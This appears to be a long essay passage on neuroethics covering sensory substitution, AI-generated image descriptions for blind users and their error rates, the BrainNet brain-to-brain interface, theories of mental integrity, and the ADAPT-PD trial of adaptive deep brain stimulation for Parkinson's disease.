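Philosophers disagree about what sensory substitution is like for a trained user. Susan Hurley and Alva Noë argue that the experience becomes like vision, because the character of an experience depends on how the signal changes when the person moves, and signals from a camera change much as signals from the eyes do. Bach-y-Rita likewise wrote in *Tactile Sensory Substitution for Blindness* that "we see with our brain, not our eyes", and cited blind users who could catch a ball rolling across a table.

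Ned Block and Jesse Prinz hold that the user still experiences touch and has learned to judge from it where things are. A blind person using a cane likewise notices the kerb at its far end rather than the handle in her palm, yet few people would say she sees the kerb. A user's ability to catch a ball doesn't settle the matter, because both sides can explain how the user knows where the ball is.

Users' reports are hard to interpret. In one study, blindfolded sighted people found the vOICe more like vision when they were locating an object and more like hearing when they were identifying one, and some compared it to sonar. A woman who had lost her sight later in life reported that, with years of use, the sounds gave her depth, smooth movement and even colours. The vOICe conveys only shades of grey, so the colours can't have come from the device. Deroy and Auvray think they may have come from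 her memories of familiar objects.

Brain recordings don't settle the dispute either, because activity in the visual cortex can go with a feeling of touch. Trained users' visual cortex becomes more active when they use these devices, which looks like support for Hurley and Noë. But Ron Kupers and his colleagues magnetically stimulated the visual cortex of blind people before and after they trained with the tongue display. Before training, none of them felt anything on the tongue. Afterwards, three of the eight who had been blind from early in life did, and so did one of the five who had lost their sight later.

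Deroy and Auvray reject the choice between vision and touch, and compare learning to use the devices with learning to read. A child who learns to read already understands spoken words, and writing gives her a second way to reach them, through her eyes. She doesn't start to hear with her eyes, and she can still look at the letters as shapes, but with practice she grasps the word without working through it letter by letter. Similarly, a user of the vOICe learns to get from a sound to an object she already knows about. People do recognise a new object faster with the vOICe if it belongs to a category they trained on.

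If the comparison with reading holds, users of the vOICe should miss a small change in a familiar object, just as readers often miss the swapped letters in "jugde" because they recognise the whole word. Deroy and Auvray hadn't tested this prediction, and they concede that the comparison suits the vOICe better than the chair. Users of the vOICe have to learn the code that links pitch to height, whereas a round patch on the back already has the shape of the circle it represents.

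### What a trained user can still refuse

If Deroy and Auvray are right, automatic interpretation doesn't require a special route into the brain. Printed words arrive through the eyes, but literate adults can't choose not to understand them. In an experiment by the psychologist John Ridley Stroop, people were slow to name the colour of ink when it spelled the name of another colour, although they were trying to ignore the word. A direct route doesn't guarantee influence either. The monkeys that learned to reach using pulses in the cortex couldn't interpret the pulses until they had learned the code.

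This applies only to signals that need interpretation. AK, the girl who laughed when surgeons stimulated her brain, did not have to learn what the current meant, because it made her feel amused immediately. Nobody has reported a pattern of vibrations on the back that does this.

Because the picture reaches the user through her skin, she can also attend to the vibration itself, as a reader can look at the shape of a letter, although Guarniero's account suggests that this becomes less natural with practice. Noticing the vibration would remind her that a machine is involved, but wouldn't tell her whether the picture was true. If someone replaced the live picture with a recording of an empty corridor, the pins would feel the same. She could find out by turning the camera, because the recording wouldn't move with it. To keep deceiving her, the other person would have to adjust the false picture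 to her every movement.

A user can also stop altogether by leaving the chair or taking off the headphones. Unlike a cochlear implant user who removes her processor, she keeps the hearing or touch that the device was using. She may get more use out of that sense without the device, because The vOICe competes with other sounds and, as Striem-Amit and colleagues point out, nobody can eat, drink or talk with a display on the tongue.

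### Descriptions in words

Many blind people now use a much easier method, which is to photograph something with a phone and have an AI system describe it in a sentence or two. This doesn't require months of training, and the user can ask the system questions, which she can't do with a device that vibrates pins against her skin. But the AI system has already interpreted the picture before she hears anything, whereas the vOICe follows a fixed rule and leaves her to work out what is there.

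Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, studied how well this works. Twenty blind and low-vision people used an app based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. The researchers judged 91.8% of its first descriptions to be free of invented details. Participants then asked 549 follow-up questions that could be answered from the photographs. The app answered 56.6% of these correctly, and 22.2% of its answers were wholly or partly false. That share rose to 34.6% for questions about text, where a mistake could be as small as reading 100 milligrams as 200 on a medicine label. Follow-up questions tend to be about small details, so a higher error rate is unsurprising, but people ask them because they want those details. Newer models may do better.

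Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average. They gave one of the two lowest ratings in only 26 of 446 completed diary entries, usually after they had acted on an answer or asked a sighted person. One man asked whether there was blue mould on his cheese. The app answered no, but a friend nearby could see some. Without the friend, he would have had little reason to doubt the answer, and asking again would only have given him another answer from the same app.

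*SceneScout* (2025) describes a prototype in which an AI agent explores street photographs for blind users. Its descriptions were accurate 72% of the time, but many of the errors were believable additions or mistakes about where something was, and plausible errors like these are the hardest to catch.

Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested whether comparing descriptions helps blind people find unreliable claims. Fifteen blind people looked for such claims in descriptions of nine difficult images. They found an average of 0.53 per image when given one description, 2.24 when given nine descriptions from three models, and 2.62 when given a summary of where the nine agreed and disagreed. They also trusted the summary less than a single description, rating its reliability at 3.93 out of 7 compared with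 5.78.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the improvement, because nine descriptions contain more mistakes to find than one, but the participants' reasons did become more useful. They mostly complained that a single description lacked detail, which does little to show whether the rest is true, whereas with several descriptions they nearly always pointed to a contradiction. The method fails when all the models make the same mistake, and participants also rejected some correct claims.

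Blind users also check descriptions by taking another photograph from a different angle, touching or smelling the object, or asking someone who can see it. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a study of AI descriptions for blind people who make 3D models, cites an earlier experiment that found people became more sceptical of AI errors when they explored an image by touch instead of only reading its caption. They could choose which part of the image to explore next, much as the users in the dental chair could turn the camera.

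## Messages delivered to the brain by magnetic stimulation

A brain-to-brain interface records activity in one person's brain, turns it into a signal and uses that signal to stimulate another person's brain. The message is very simple, usually a yes or a no, and does not pass through the recipient's senses. The best-known example, BrainNet, has become a test case in a dispute about whether influencing someone's brain directly is worse than influencing them through their eyes and ears.

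### Three people and a falling block

Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2018), in *BrainNet*, had groups of three people play a simplified version of Tetris from separate rooms. A block fell towards a line with a gap in it, and one player, the receiver, had to decide whether to turn the block upside down to make it fit. The receiver could see the block but not the line. The other two players, the senders, could see both but could communicate with the receiver only through the interface.

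A sender advised turning the block by looking at a light beside the screen that flashed 17 times a second, or advised against it by looking at another that flashed 15 times a second. The visual cortex tends to follow the rhythm of a light that a person is attending to, so electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, picks up stronger activity at that frequency at the back of the head. Software compared the activity at the two frequencies over ten seconds and chose the stronger one. The system therefore detected which light a sender was attending to, which is much easier than detecting the decision itself.

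A computer then sent each answer to the receiver by transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which passes through the skull and causes a current in the cortex beneath. Over the visual cortex, a strong enough pulse makes the person see a flash of light, called a phosphene. A strong pulse meant "rotate", and a weaker one, which produced no flash, meant "do not rotate". The receiver got one pulse for each sender, eight seconds apart for safety, and a prompt on the screen showed whose answer it was. The receiver then made the move using the same kind of flashing lights. The block dropped halfway, the senders saw what the receiver had done, and everyone repeated the procedure so that the receiver could correct a mistake.

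The researchers adjusted the pulses for each receiver beforehand. They found the strength at which the receiver saw a flash half the time, then raised it in steps of 5% until ten pulses in a row each produced a flash. For the other answer, they lowered the strength until ten pulses in a row produced no flash.

Each pulse could carry at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each EEG reading took about ten seconds and the pulses were eight seconds apart, so a round took roughly half a minute to deliver two bits.

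Five groups played 16 trials each and made the right move in an average of 13 (81.25%), compared with 50% for guessing. The University of Washington (2019), where the researchers worked, called the system the first network of more than two brains and the first case of a person both receiving and sending information using only the brain. However, the sound and feel of the TMS coil may have helped the receivers. The coil clicks and taps the scalp when it fires, more strongly for a stronger pulse, and Jiang and colleagues don't describe any attempt to mask this.

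### The unreliable sender

In each group, the software also picked one sender at random and made that person's answers wrong on ten of the sixteen trials, in both rounds. The researchers wanted to see whether the receiver would learn whom to trust.

If the other sender had always been right, the two senders would have agreed on six trials and disagreed on ten. A receiver who didn't know which sender to believe would have had to guess on those ten, getting about 6 + 5 = 11 trials right, or 69%. A receiver who always followed the better sender would have got all sixteen right. The groups' average of 81% lies between these figures, although the real senders and the equipment also made some mistakes.

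Jiang and colleagues measured each sender's influence with mutual information, which expresses in bits how well one person's decisions predict another's:

MI = Σ p(r, s) log₂ [p(r, s) / (p(r) p(s))]

Here r is the receiver's decision, s is the sender's, and p(r, s) is how often the two occur together. The sum covers the four possible pairs of decisions. The result is 0 if the receiver's decisions are unrelated to the sender's, and 1 if they always match and both answers are equally common. The average was 0.336 bits for the reliable senders and 0.051 for the unreliable ones. Small samples tend to inflate this measure, and the researchers estimated the error at about 0.045 bits, which they called negligible. That error is small compared with the first average but almost as large as the second, so the unreliable senders may have had practically no influence.

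To see how trust developed, the researchers divided each session into four blocks of four trials. The receivers' decisions followed the reliable sender more closely from block to block, with no similar rise for the unreliable one. Because the blocks were so short, the researchers had to pool all five groups, so the result shows a trend across the receivers but not whether each of them learned.

Jiang and colleagues write that receivers learned whom to trust "based solely on the information transmitted directly to their brains". This is an overstatement because the screen also showed receivers after every trial whether the block had fitted. Without that, they could not have learned which sender was usually wrong. Unlike the weighting of sight and touch, which seems to happen automatically, this learning depended on checking each sender's advice against the result.

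The receivers also mistakenly came to distrust a sender because of errors that the software had introduced. When the software changed an answer, the screen still presented it as the sender's decision, and nothing the receivers saw or felt could have revealed the change. Someone who altered text messages on their way to a reader could damage the writer's reputation in the same way, so the problem isn't unique to brain stimulation.

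### Why the receivers could weigh the message

The receivers knew what a flash meant before the game started. The flash could affect the move only through their understanding of the code, because a spot of light doesn't make anyone want to turn a block over. The receivers also knew when to expect each pulse, whereas AK didn't know when the current was on. Because they were waiting for an answer, even a pulse too weak to produce a visible flash counted as one. After the two pulses, a receiver still had to choose a move and spend several seconds signalling it.

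An earlier interface left out this last step. In 2013, Rajesh Rao, one of the BrainNet researchers, and his colleagues demonstrated the first human brain-to-brain interface. They read a sender's intention to move and then stimulated the receiver's motor cortex, which moved the receiver's hand and completed the task. The receiver could notice the movement, as Penfield's patients did, but only after it had happened. In 2015, Stocco and colleagues used an interface to play a version of Twenty Questions, in which the receiver chose the questions by touching a screen. Pais-Vieira and colleagues connected the brains of several rats through implanted electrodes and used the connected brains to solve problems, including a weather forecast, although the rats did not know what the task was or that they were cooperating.

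In both the 2013 experiment and BrainNet, the magnetic pulse passed through the skull into the brain. Whether the receiver could weigh its effect depended on which part of the cortex the pulse reached and on what the receiver knew.

The BrainNet receivers could discount a flash, but they couldn't block it by closing their eyes. To avoid seeing these flashes, called phosphenes, they would have had to move away from the coil.

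### Does the route matter?

The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel distinguish indirect from direct influences on a person, and they think the difference matters. They call an influence indirect if it reaches her through her external senses and her mind then processes it, as with speech. They call it direct if it reaches her brain by any other means, such as an electrode or a drug. According to Cassinadri's *The Right to Mental Integrity* (2025), they argue that a person controls an outside influence by being able to "detect, filter, engage with, and counteract" it, and that she can do much less of this when the influence is direct.

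BrainNet does not fit this view well. Receivers detected the flash, thought about it and learned to disregard the sender who was usually wrong. They could do everything on the list except filter the flash out beforehand. The flash met one part of Bublitz and Merkel's definition but not the other, because it did not arrive through the eyes but the receiver's mind still processed it as a message.

Scents also complicate the distinction between direct and indirect influence. Suppose a supermarket fills its entrance with the smell of fresh bread to make customers hungry. The smell counts as indirect because it enters through the nose. But a customer may not notice it, or may not connect it with the extra food in her basket. She can also become hungry without considering whether she has a reason to eat. Still, Bublitz and Merkel have a point when they discuss a restaurant that spikes drinks with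 a substance that increases appetite. The supermarket's customer can at least smell the bread, work out what the shop is doing and leave, while the restaurant's customer has nothing to alert her.

The philosopher Neil Levy defends the opposite view, which he calls the parity principle. He argues that the means by which someone intervenes in her own mind or another person's don't matter morally, only the effect on the person. One argument for this principle relies on the theory of the extended mind, which Levy discusses in *Neuroethics and the extended mind* (2011). According to this theory, anything that does the same job as a process in the brain is part of the mind, even if it is outside the skull. If a man with a failing memory relies on a notebook as other people rely on their memories, then tearing out a page does to him what erasing a memory does to them. *Neuroethics and the Ethical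 Parity Principle* (2014) rejects the version of Levy's principle that depends on this theory and substantially modifies a second version. But even someone who doubts that a notebook is part of anyone's mind can ask why the means should matter when the effects are the same.

Levy's principle is sensible when applied to BrainNet. If the researchers had replaced the coil with a lamp and kept the same code, the receivers would have had the same information and the same reasons to doubt it. Apart from any medical risk, it is hard to see why using the coil would be worse.

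What it implies about the bread depends on what counts as an effect. If only the customers' hunger counts, and they are equally hungry, then the smell and the spiked drink are equally bad, which few people would accept. Levy could reply that the effects differ, since only one customer has a chance of finding out why she is hungry. But this reply treats a person's control over an influence as one of its effects, and control was already Bublitz and Merkel's concern. Much of their disagreement with Levy is therefore about a factual question, how often direct influences leave people with less control.

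Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, point out that someone who makes you retch by spiking your drink has violated your body, but someone who does it by telling a disgusting story hasn't. The reaction is the same, so the means must matter. They think the same may be true of minds. In another example, a barista secretly puts a mild antidepressant in a customer's coffee because he looks sad. If she had cheered him up just as much with a joke, she would have done nothing wrong. The joke works by giving him something to find funny, and he is free not to find it funny.

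### Bypassing a person's reasoning

Cassinadri describes an argument by Zohny and colleagues that uses brain-to-brain interfaces to distinguish how an influence reaches a person from how much control she has over it. The receiver gets information that has not come through her senses, but she perceives it much as she would a sight or sound and can question it before it changes what she believes. Zohny and colleagues conclude that people should worry about loss of control, and that the directness of an influence has no moral importance of its own because it is only an imperfect proxy for that loss.

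Cassinadri accepts this argument and adopts the philosopher Thomas Douglas's term "by-passing influences" for direct or indirect influences that do not engage a person's autonomous and rational thought. In his book *Protecting Minds*, Douglas argues for a right against actions that significantly change a person's mental states through processes that are insensitive to the reasons for or against the change, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'*. The clearest violations are interventions that physically alter the brain without consent. He also counts some psychological influences as violations, such as subliminal images and loot boxes, the random rewards in video games that condition players to keep playing. Douglas supports this right partly with cases where it seems to best explain why an influence is wrong, and partly by arguing that people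 own themselves and therefore their minds.

His test gives different results for the two mental changes that BrainNet causes in the receiver. She sees a flash, regardless of any reasons she has for or against seeing it. She also forms a belief about whether to turn the block, and this depends on her reasons, including how often the sender has been right. If the test applied to the flash alone, BrainNet would bypass reasoning, but so would an ordinary lamp, since people can't argue themselves out of seeing that either. The test should apply to the belief, because that is what could lead the receiver astray. A device therefore can't simply be classed as bypassing reasoning or not, because it may bypass reasoning about one mental state and engage it about another.

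A scent bypasses reasoning when it produces a mood or an appetite. To avoid condemning all perfume, Douglas adds that the change must be significant, which depends on how many mental states it affects, how central they are to the person, and how large and lasting the change is. Cassinadri concludes that someone whose perfume stirs slight emotions in other people does nothing wrong, but a chemist whose perfume made everyone fall in love with him would violate their liberty. Both perfumes would enter through the nose, so the difference is in the strength of their effects.

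Cassinadri admits that nobody has said exactly where a bypassing influence becomes significant. He mentions the alternative of treating every bypassing influence as significant but allowing those that serve a legally protected interest, such as expressing oneself through perfume. The difficulty would then be deciding which interests deserve protection. A supermarket that uses the smell of bread could hardly claim an interest in self-expression.

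A second gap is that an influence can engage a person's reasoning and still mislead her. On the ten trials in which BrainNet's software changed an answer, the receiver understood the message and weighed it, so the software gave her false information without bypassing her reasoning. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* (2024) defines the right as one to form attitudes in light of reasons, but a receiver who believes a false answer has arguably done so. An account of bypassing therefore needs a separate account of deception, whether the message arrives as a flash or as a sentence.

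### What mental integrity protects

Bublitz and Merkel's concern, like Douglas's, is part of a wider debate about mental integrity. The term is modelled on bodily integrity, a person's claim that others not touch or cut her body without her consent. Philosophers disagree about what mental integrity protects, and their theories differ on whether a flash or a scent violates it.

The philosopher Andrea Lavazza has defended the broadest theory of mental integrity, which defines it as a person's mastery of her own mental states and brain data. On this view, nobody may read, spread or alter them to condition her without her consent. BrainNet does all three, so it is acceptable only because the participants consent. But people who wear perfume also alter others' moods without asking. In *Neurorights in question*, Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel (2024) object that under definitions this broad, violations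 are everywhere, which trivialises the serious ones. Aas, replying to them, discusses the related objection that such a right would demand too much, since people generally have no duty to avoid influencing each other's minds.

Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a narrower test in 2017. An action threatens mental integrity if it directly accesses and manipulates neural signalling, lacks the person's informed consent, and causes physical or psychological harm. By this test, BrainNet is clearly not a threat, since the receivers had consented and the flash did them no apparent harm. But the love perfume is not a threat either, because it acts indirectly, through the nose, even if its victims leave their families for the chemist. Mendlow (2018), in the *Yale Law Journal*, likewise describes mental integrity as freedom from "direct and forcible manipulation". Even without the requirement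 that the manipulation be forcible, requiring it to be direct would still exclude the perfume.

Zohny and colleagues reserve the term for alienation, a harm in which a person no longer recognises her mental states as her own. They argue that a patient can suffer it even from treatment she has agreed to, such as deep brain stimulation. The man with Parkinson's disease who did things he both wanted and didn't want to do might be an example. Neither the flash nor the smell of bread alienates anyone, but neither would a really successful manipulation. Someone who fell in love because of a perfume would probably feel that the love was entirely hers, just as AK felt that the surgeons were funny. If alienation were the only concern, a manipulator could avoid blame by hiding the manipulation better. Zohny and colleagues can still object to the perfume on the grounds that she has lost control, but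 mental integrity then has little to do with what makes it wrong.

Cassinadri tries to combine what is right in these theories by separating a person's claim to cognitive liberty, meaning control over her own brain and mind, from her claim to mental integrity. A significant bypassing influence without consent violates her cognitive liberty, and it also violates her mental integrity if it harms her by causing distress or impairing a mental ability. He borrows an example from Douglas in which one manipulator makes a man named Lucien gloomy while he is dreaming, and another then makes him less gloomy. Neither change involves Lucien's reasoning, so a theory based only on control would treat them alike, but only the first harms him.

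This is the most useful of these theories for write-in interfaces, because a stimulator can change a person's mood in a way she would welcome and still take a decision away from her. Under this theory, BrainNet is not objectionable on either count, and the love perfume is objectionable while ordinary perfume is not. Whoever applies the theory still has to make the hard judgment about significance.

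### What is left of a difference in kind

In *Why Means Matter* (2020), Bublitz argues that direct and indirect interventions differ intrinsically, that these differences don't depend on treating mind and brain as separate, and that the law should take them into account. BrainNet counts against the claim that the differences are intrinsic. Its receivers could evaluate the messages they got through brain stimulation, so stimulation doesn't in itself deprive people of the ability to evaluate an influence.

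People have a lifetime's experience of checking what they see and hear, and they can usually turn away or ask someone else. They have no such experience or options with a magnetic pulse to the brain unless someone provides a substitute, as Jiang and colleagues did with the code, the prompts and the results on the screen. It is therefore reasonable to ask anyone who stimulates a person's brain to show how that person will notice the influence and check it, though few people would ask this of someone who is just talking to her.

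A message also differs from a direct change in mood, desire or movement because it affects a person's actions only after she has interpreted it, while a change in mood affects how she interprets everything else. Both can come through either the senses or stimulation, since the smell of bread changes a state and a phosphene can carry a message. Speech and writing are better for messages, because they can present a detailed argument, while BrainNet needed about half a minute to deliver two answers. Stimulation is better at changing states, and a current frightened one of the Parkinson's patients more than any shop's scent could. Present-day stimulators therefore tend to influence people by changing their states, which leaves less room for judgment than a message does, although they don't have to be used this way.

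More powerful brain-to-brain interfaces might blur this distinction. Jiang and colleagues hoped to send more than one bit at a time, possibly by stimulating areas of the cortex involved in more complex thought to convey "semantic concepts". This has not yet been achieved. The 2026 survey *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* still uses BrainNet as its example and treats networks for exchanging thoughts and emotions as theoretical. If someone did send such concepts, the receiver would need help to recognise them as messages, because they would feel like her own ideas, unlike a flash of light in a dark part of the visual field, which is plainly odd.

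## Adaptive brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease

In adaptive deep brain stimulation, electrodes record a rhythm in the brain, and a stimulator in the chest compares the rhythm's strength with a threshold set by a clinician. The stimulator then raises or lowers the current, sometimes within a quarter of a second. Unlike BrainNet's receivers, who knew when each pulse was due, patients get no notice of these changes.

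The FDA approved Medtronic's adaptive brain stimulation system for Parkinson's disease on 20 February 2025. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), the approval involved no new hardware. Medtronic had built the adaptive function into its Percept stimulators and left it disabled, so clinicians could now enable it in people who already had implants. An implant can therefore gain a new way of acting on the brain without another operation.

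### The rhythm that controls the current

Many people with Parkinson's disease take levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. As a dose wears off, slowness and stiffness return. When the drug is at its strongest, some patients have involuntary movements called dyskinesias. Conventional stimulation delivers a fixed current, which can therefore be too weak at some times and too strong at others.

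The adaptive system tracks these changes by recording the field potential around its electrodes, which sit in the subthalamic nucleus or part of the pallidum, both deep in the brain. In Parkinson's disease, many cells there tend to become active together 13 to 30 times a second, a pattern called the beta rhythm. This rhythm usually strengthens as levodopa wears off and weakens when the drug or the stimulation takes effect.

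To measure the rhythm, the stimulator samples the voltage 250 times a second and uses a Fourier transform to separate the signal into frequencies. It then adds up the power, or strength, within a band 5 hertz wide around the patient's peak. The peak can lie from 8 to 30 hertz, so in some patients the signal is slower than beta.

Beta power is an imperfect biomarker. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) reports that beta power explains only about 17% to 20% of the differences in symptom severity between patients, though this figure doesn't show how well it tracks changes within one patient, which is what a device needs. Beta power follows stiffness and slowness better than tremor. Heartbeats and body movements can also contaminate the recording and make the device change the current unnecessarily.

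### One threshold or two

*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes how clinicians set up the two modes of Medtronic's system. Clinicians first find the highest current that controls symptoms without troublesome side effects while the patient is off medication, then the lowest current that still controls symptoms while the patient is on it. The stimulator stays within these limits.

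Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stimulation limits are 2.0 and 3.5 milliamperes (mA). Without medication, the patient's beta power averages 140 units with stimulation off, 100 at 2.0 mA and 60 at 3.5 mA.

In dual-threshold mode, the clinician uses the last two figures as thresholds. The current rises when power is above 100, falls when it is below 60, and stays the same in between. By default, the current changes slowly. If it takes 2.5 minutes to rise through the whole range and 5 minutes to fall back, it rises by 0.6 mA a minute and falls by 0.3 mA a minute.

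One morning, the patient's pill wears off while the current is at 2.3 mA, and her beta power climbs to 120. The current rises for a minute and a half to 3.2 mA, and stays there because her beta power has dropped to 95. After she takes another pill, her beta power drops to 50. Without the drug, even the strongest current lowered it only to 60, so the drop to 50 suggests that the drug is now helping. The current then falls over four minutes to its lower limit of 2.0 mA.

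Single-threshold mode uses one number, by default three quarters of the way from the power with stimulation off to the power at the upper limit:

threshold = 140 − 0.75 × (140 − 60) = 80

When power stays above 80 for a few tenths of a second, the current goes to the upper limit within 250 milliseconds. When power stays below 80, it drops to the lower limit just as fast. The same reading can therefore have different effects in the two modes:

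| Beta power | Dual-threshold mode | Single-threshold mode |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | Current rises by 0.6 mA a minute, up to 3.5 mA | Current goes to 3.5 mA |
| 95 | Current stays the same | Current goes to 3.5 mA |
| 70 | Current stays the same | Current goes to 2.0 mA |
| 50 | Current falls by 0.3 mA a minute, down to 2.0 mA | Current goes to 2.0 mA |

Engineers designed the fast mode to shorten long bursts of beta activity, and the slow mode to follow the effect of medication. In the fast mode, when beta power crosses a threshold on one side of the brain, the current changes on both sides. Both modes control beta power, and they affect symptoms only to the extent that symptoms vary with it. If a patient's hand shakes while her beta power is low, the current will stay low.

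### Who sets what

The clinician chooses the frequency band, the mode, the thresholds, the limits on the current and how fast it changes, all from ranges that Medtronic built into the software. The algorithm changes only the strength of the current and can't exceed the clinician's limits, whereas Black, in Frankfurt's story, would do whatever it took to get his way.

The patient can pause the adaptive mode with a handheld controller. Pausing returns the current to a fixed level that the clinician has programmed, which the FDA stresses is different from turning stimulation off. She can also turn the stimulator off. A person who can't operate the controller and has nobody to help should not receive the implant.

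These controls let the patient suspend all automatic changes but not reject a particular one, and she may not know when one has happened. Stanslaski and colleagues mention an earlier study in which patients' awareness of adaptive stimulation, for example through tingling, depended on how fast the current rose or fell. Clinicians in the Medtronic trial adjusted the fast mode so that it worked without tingling. Patients presumably welcomed this, but it removed a sensation that could have helped them notice when the current was changing.

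### The ADAPT-PD trial

The approval is based on ADAPT-PD, which Medtronic sponsored and ran at ten centres in the United States, Canada and Europe. Scott Stanslaski, who led the methods paper, is a Medtronic engineer and one of the inventors of the sensing technology, according to Medtronic's *Groundbreaking study published in the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA)* (2025). An independent committee monitored participants' safety and data quality. Medtronic wrote the questionnaire that asked patients which kind of stimulation they preferred.

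The trial randomised the comparison between two adaptive modes, but not the comparison with continuous stimulation. Practical Neurology's *FDA Approves Deep Brain Stimulation Systems for Parkinson Disease* calls the trial randomised, while the subtitle of *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025) calls it nonrandomised, and both are partly right. All participants first spent a month on their usual continuous stimulation. Clinicians then spent up to two months adjusting the adaptive modes. Participants who found both modes acceptable tried each for 30 days in a random order, without being told which one was on. However, everyone knew when the adaptive part had begun.

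The trial enrolled 68 people who were already doing well on continuous stimulation. Fifteen left early on, mostly because their beta or alpha signal was not clean enough to pass the screening. Forty-five reached the evaluation, 30 of them in both modes.

The main outcome was "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia, the hours when a patient's symptoms are under control and involuntary movements don't bother her. Participants recorded it in a diary. The trial would succeed if at least half of them did about as well on adaptive stimulation as on continuous. The original plan allowed a loss of up to one standard deviation. The researchers later added a limit of two hours a day, and the success rates they report use that limit, so someone who lost an hour and a half of good time every day would count as a success.

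| Result compared with continuous stimulation | Dual threshold | Single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Participants evaluated | 40 | 35 |
| Met the two-hour goal | 91% | 79% |
| Average change in good "on" time per day | +1.3 hours | +0.6 hours |
| Participants who did better / worse | 22 / 13 | 13 / 16 |
| Participants with side effects of stimulation in the evaluation month | 5 | 8 |

The average gain in dual-threshold mode is just above one hour, the change that Medtronic treats as noticeable to patients. Koeglsperger and colleagues point out that a first deep brain stimulator often adds three to five hours, and that reprogramming a continuous one may add about as much as the adaptive mode did. The participants knew which treatment they were getting, so some of the gain could also come from their expectations. Medtronic's overview of the trial, *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, acknowledges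 that the company "cannot conclude superiority" over continuous stimulation. Michal Gostkowski, who led the work at one of the centres, calls the adaptive mode "just another tool for patients who need it" in Cleveland Clinic's *Trial*.

Energy use fell by 15% in single-threshold mode, but Bronte-Stewart and colleagues found no reliable difference in dual-threshold mode. The reduction doesn't guarantee a longer battery life, because recording uses power too. By Medtronic's own figures, median battery life improved by 5% a year in dual-threshold mode and fell by 4% in single-threshold mode.

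During the set-up period, participants had 60 adverse events that the clinicians linked to stimulation, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Personalized, Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Effective in Patients With PD*. Most were worsening symptoms or dyskinesias. Reprogramming resolved all but one, a case of insomnia. The device caused no serious events through about ten more months of follow-up. But these results apply to people who tolerated the adaptive modes well enough to continue, and the trial had no group that stayed on continuous stimulation over the same months.

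At the end of the evaluation, 44 of the 45 participants chose to stay on adaptive stimulation, which Medtronic presents as 98% preferring it. That figure overstates its appeal, because anyone who had found neither mode acceptable had already left. The 44 are about 85% of the 52 people for whom clinicians tried to set up adaptive stimulation, which is still a strong result.

Patients' preferences did not closely follow their diaries. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that about 45% preferred adaptive stimulation even though they had fewer hours of good "on" time with it. They suggest that these patients may have valued steadier symptoms or fewer side effects at particular times of day, which the diary doesn't record. Hope for a new treatment could also explain some of the preference. Sources disagree about patients' preferences between the two adaptive modes. Medtronic reports that 11 preferred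 dual threshold and 10 preferred single threshold, with most of the rest undecided, while Koeglsperger and colleagues report that 17 of 27 preferred dual threshold.

Studies outside the company trial are small. Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, switched eight patients to the dual-threshold mode. Well-being improved across the group, and six patients stayed on it, but again everyone knew which mode was on. Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues, in *Personalized chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation outperforms conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, ran a blinded pilot that used gamma, a faster rhythm, as the biomarker. Patients spent less time with their most bothersome symptom, and their other symptoms did not get worse. This pilot is better evidence that adapting the current can help, but the approved system uses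 a different signal.

### What patients want and what researchers fear

Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, interviewed 52 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and three and six months after it. At each interview, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much control they wanted over the stimulator's settings and how much control they felt they had over their lives. After surgery, they felt more in control of their lives but wanted less control over the stimulator, whereas the researchers had expected both ratings to rise.

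Before surgery, 49% of the 39 people with complete interviews gave reasons for wanting primary control of the settings, and 54% gave reasons for wanting none (some gave both). Six months after surgery, the figures were 31% and 77%. One participant said, "I don't want someone else having a remote telling me what to do." Others did not want control because they trusted the clinic to do its job or were afraid of harming themselves. People whose sense of control over their lives rose more tended to lose more of their wish to control the device, although the correlation was modest (−0.31).

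These patients had surgery around 2010 and received conventional stimulators, so they were handing control to a clinician. The clinician asks how they feel and can explain why she changed a setting, whereas a device that follows a threshold responds only to beta power. Still, some patients had wanted control so that they could turn the current up or down as their symptoms fluctuated, and an adaptive device may make those adjustments for them.

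Researchers who build these systems are more concerned. Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020), in *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, interviewed 23 people, nearly all working on adaptive trials. Privacy and security came up most often (91%), followed by safety (83%) and informed consent (74%). About two thirds raised concerns about automatic adjustment, such as a misleading biomarker causing too much or too little stimulation. Patients' autonomy concerned 57%. The interviewers had asked specifically about recording, automatic adjustment and data storage, so the ranking partly reflects their questions.

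One researcher doubted that a patient could fully consent in advance, because "it's almost as though the intervention is changing at each time point". Another suggested having the device alert the patient before turning itself down, so that she could override the change. That could work in dual-threshold mode, where a change takes minutes, but in single-threshold mode the alerts might come many times a minute, and each change would be over before she could respond. A third researcher opposed giving patients much control, at least over stimulation of the brain's reward system, because they might abuse it.

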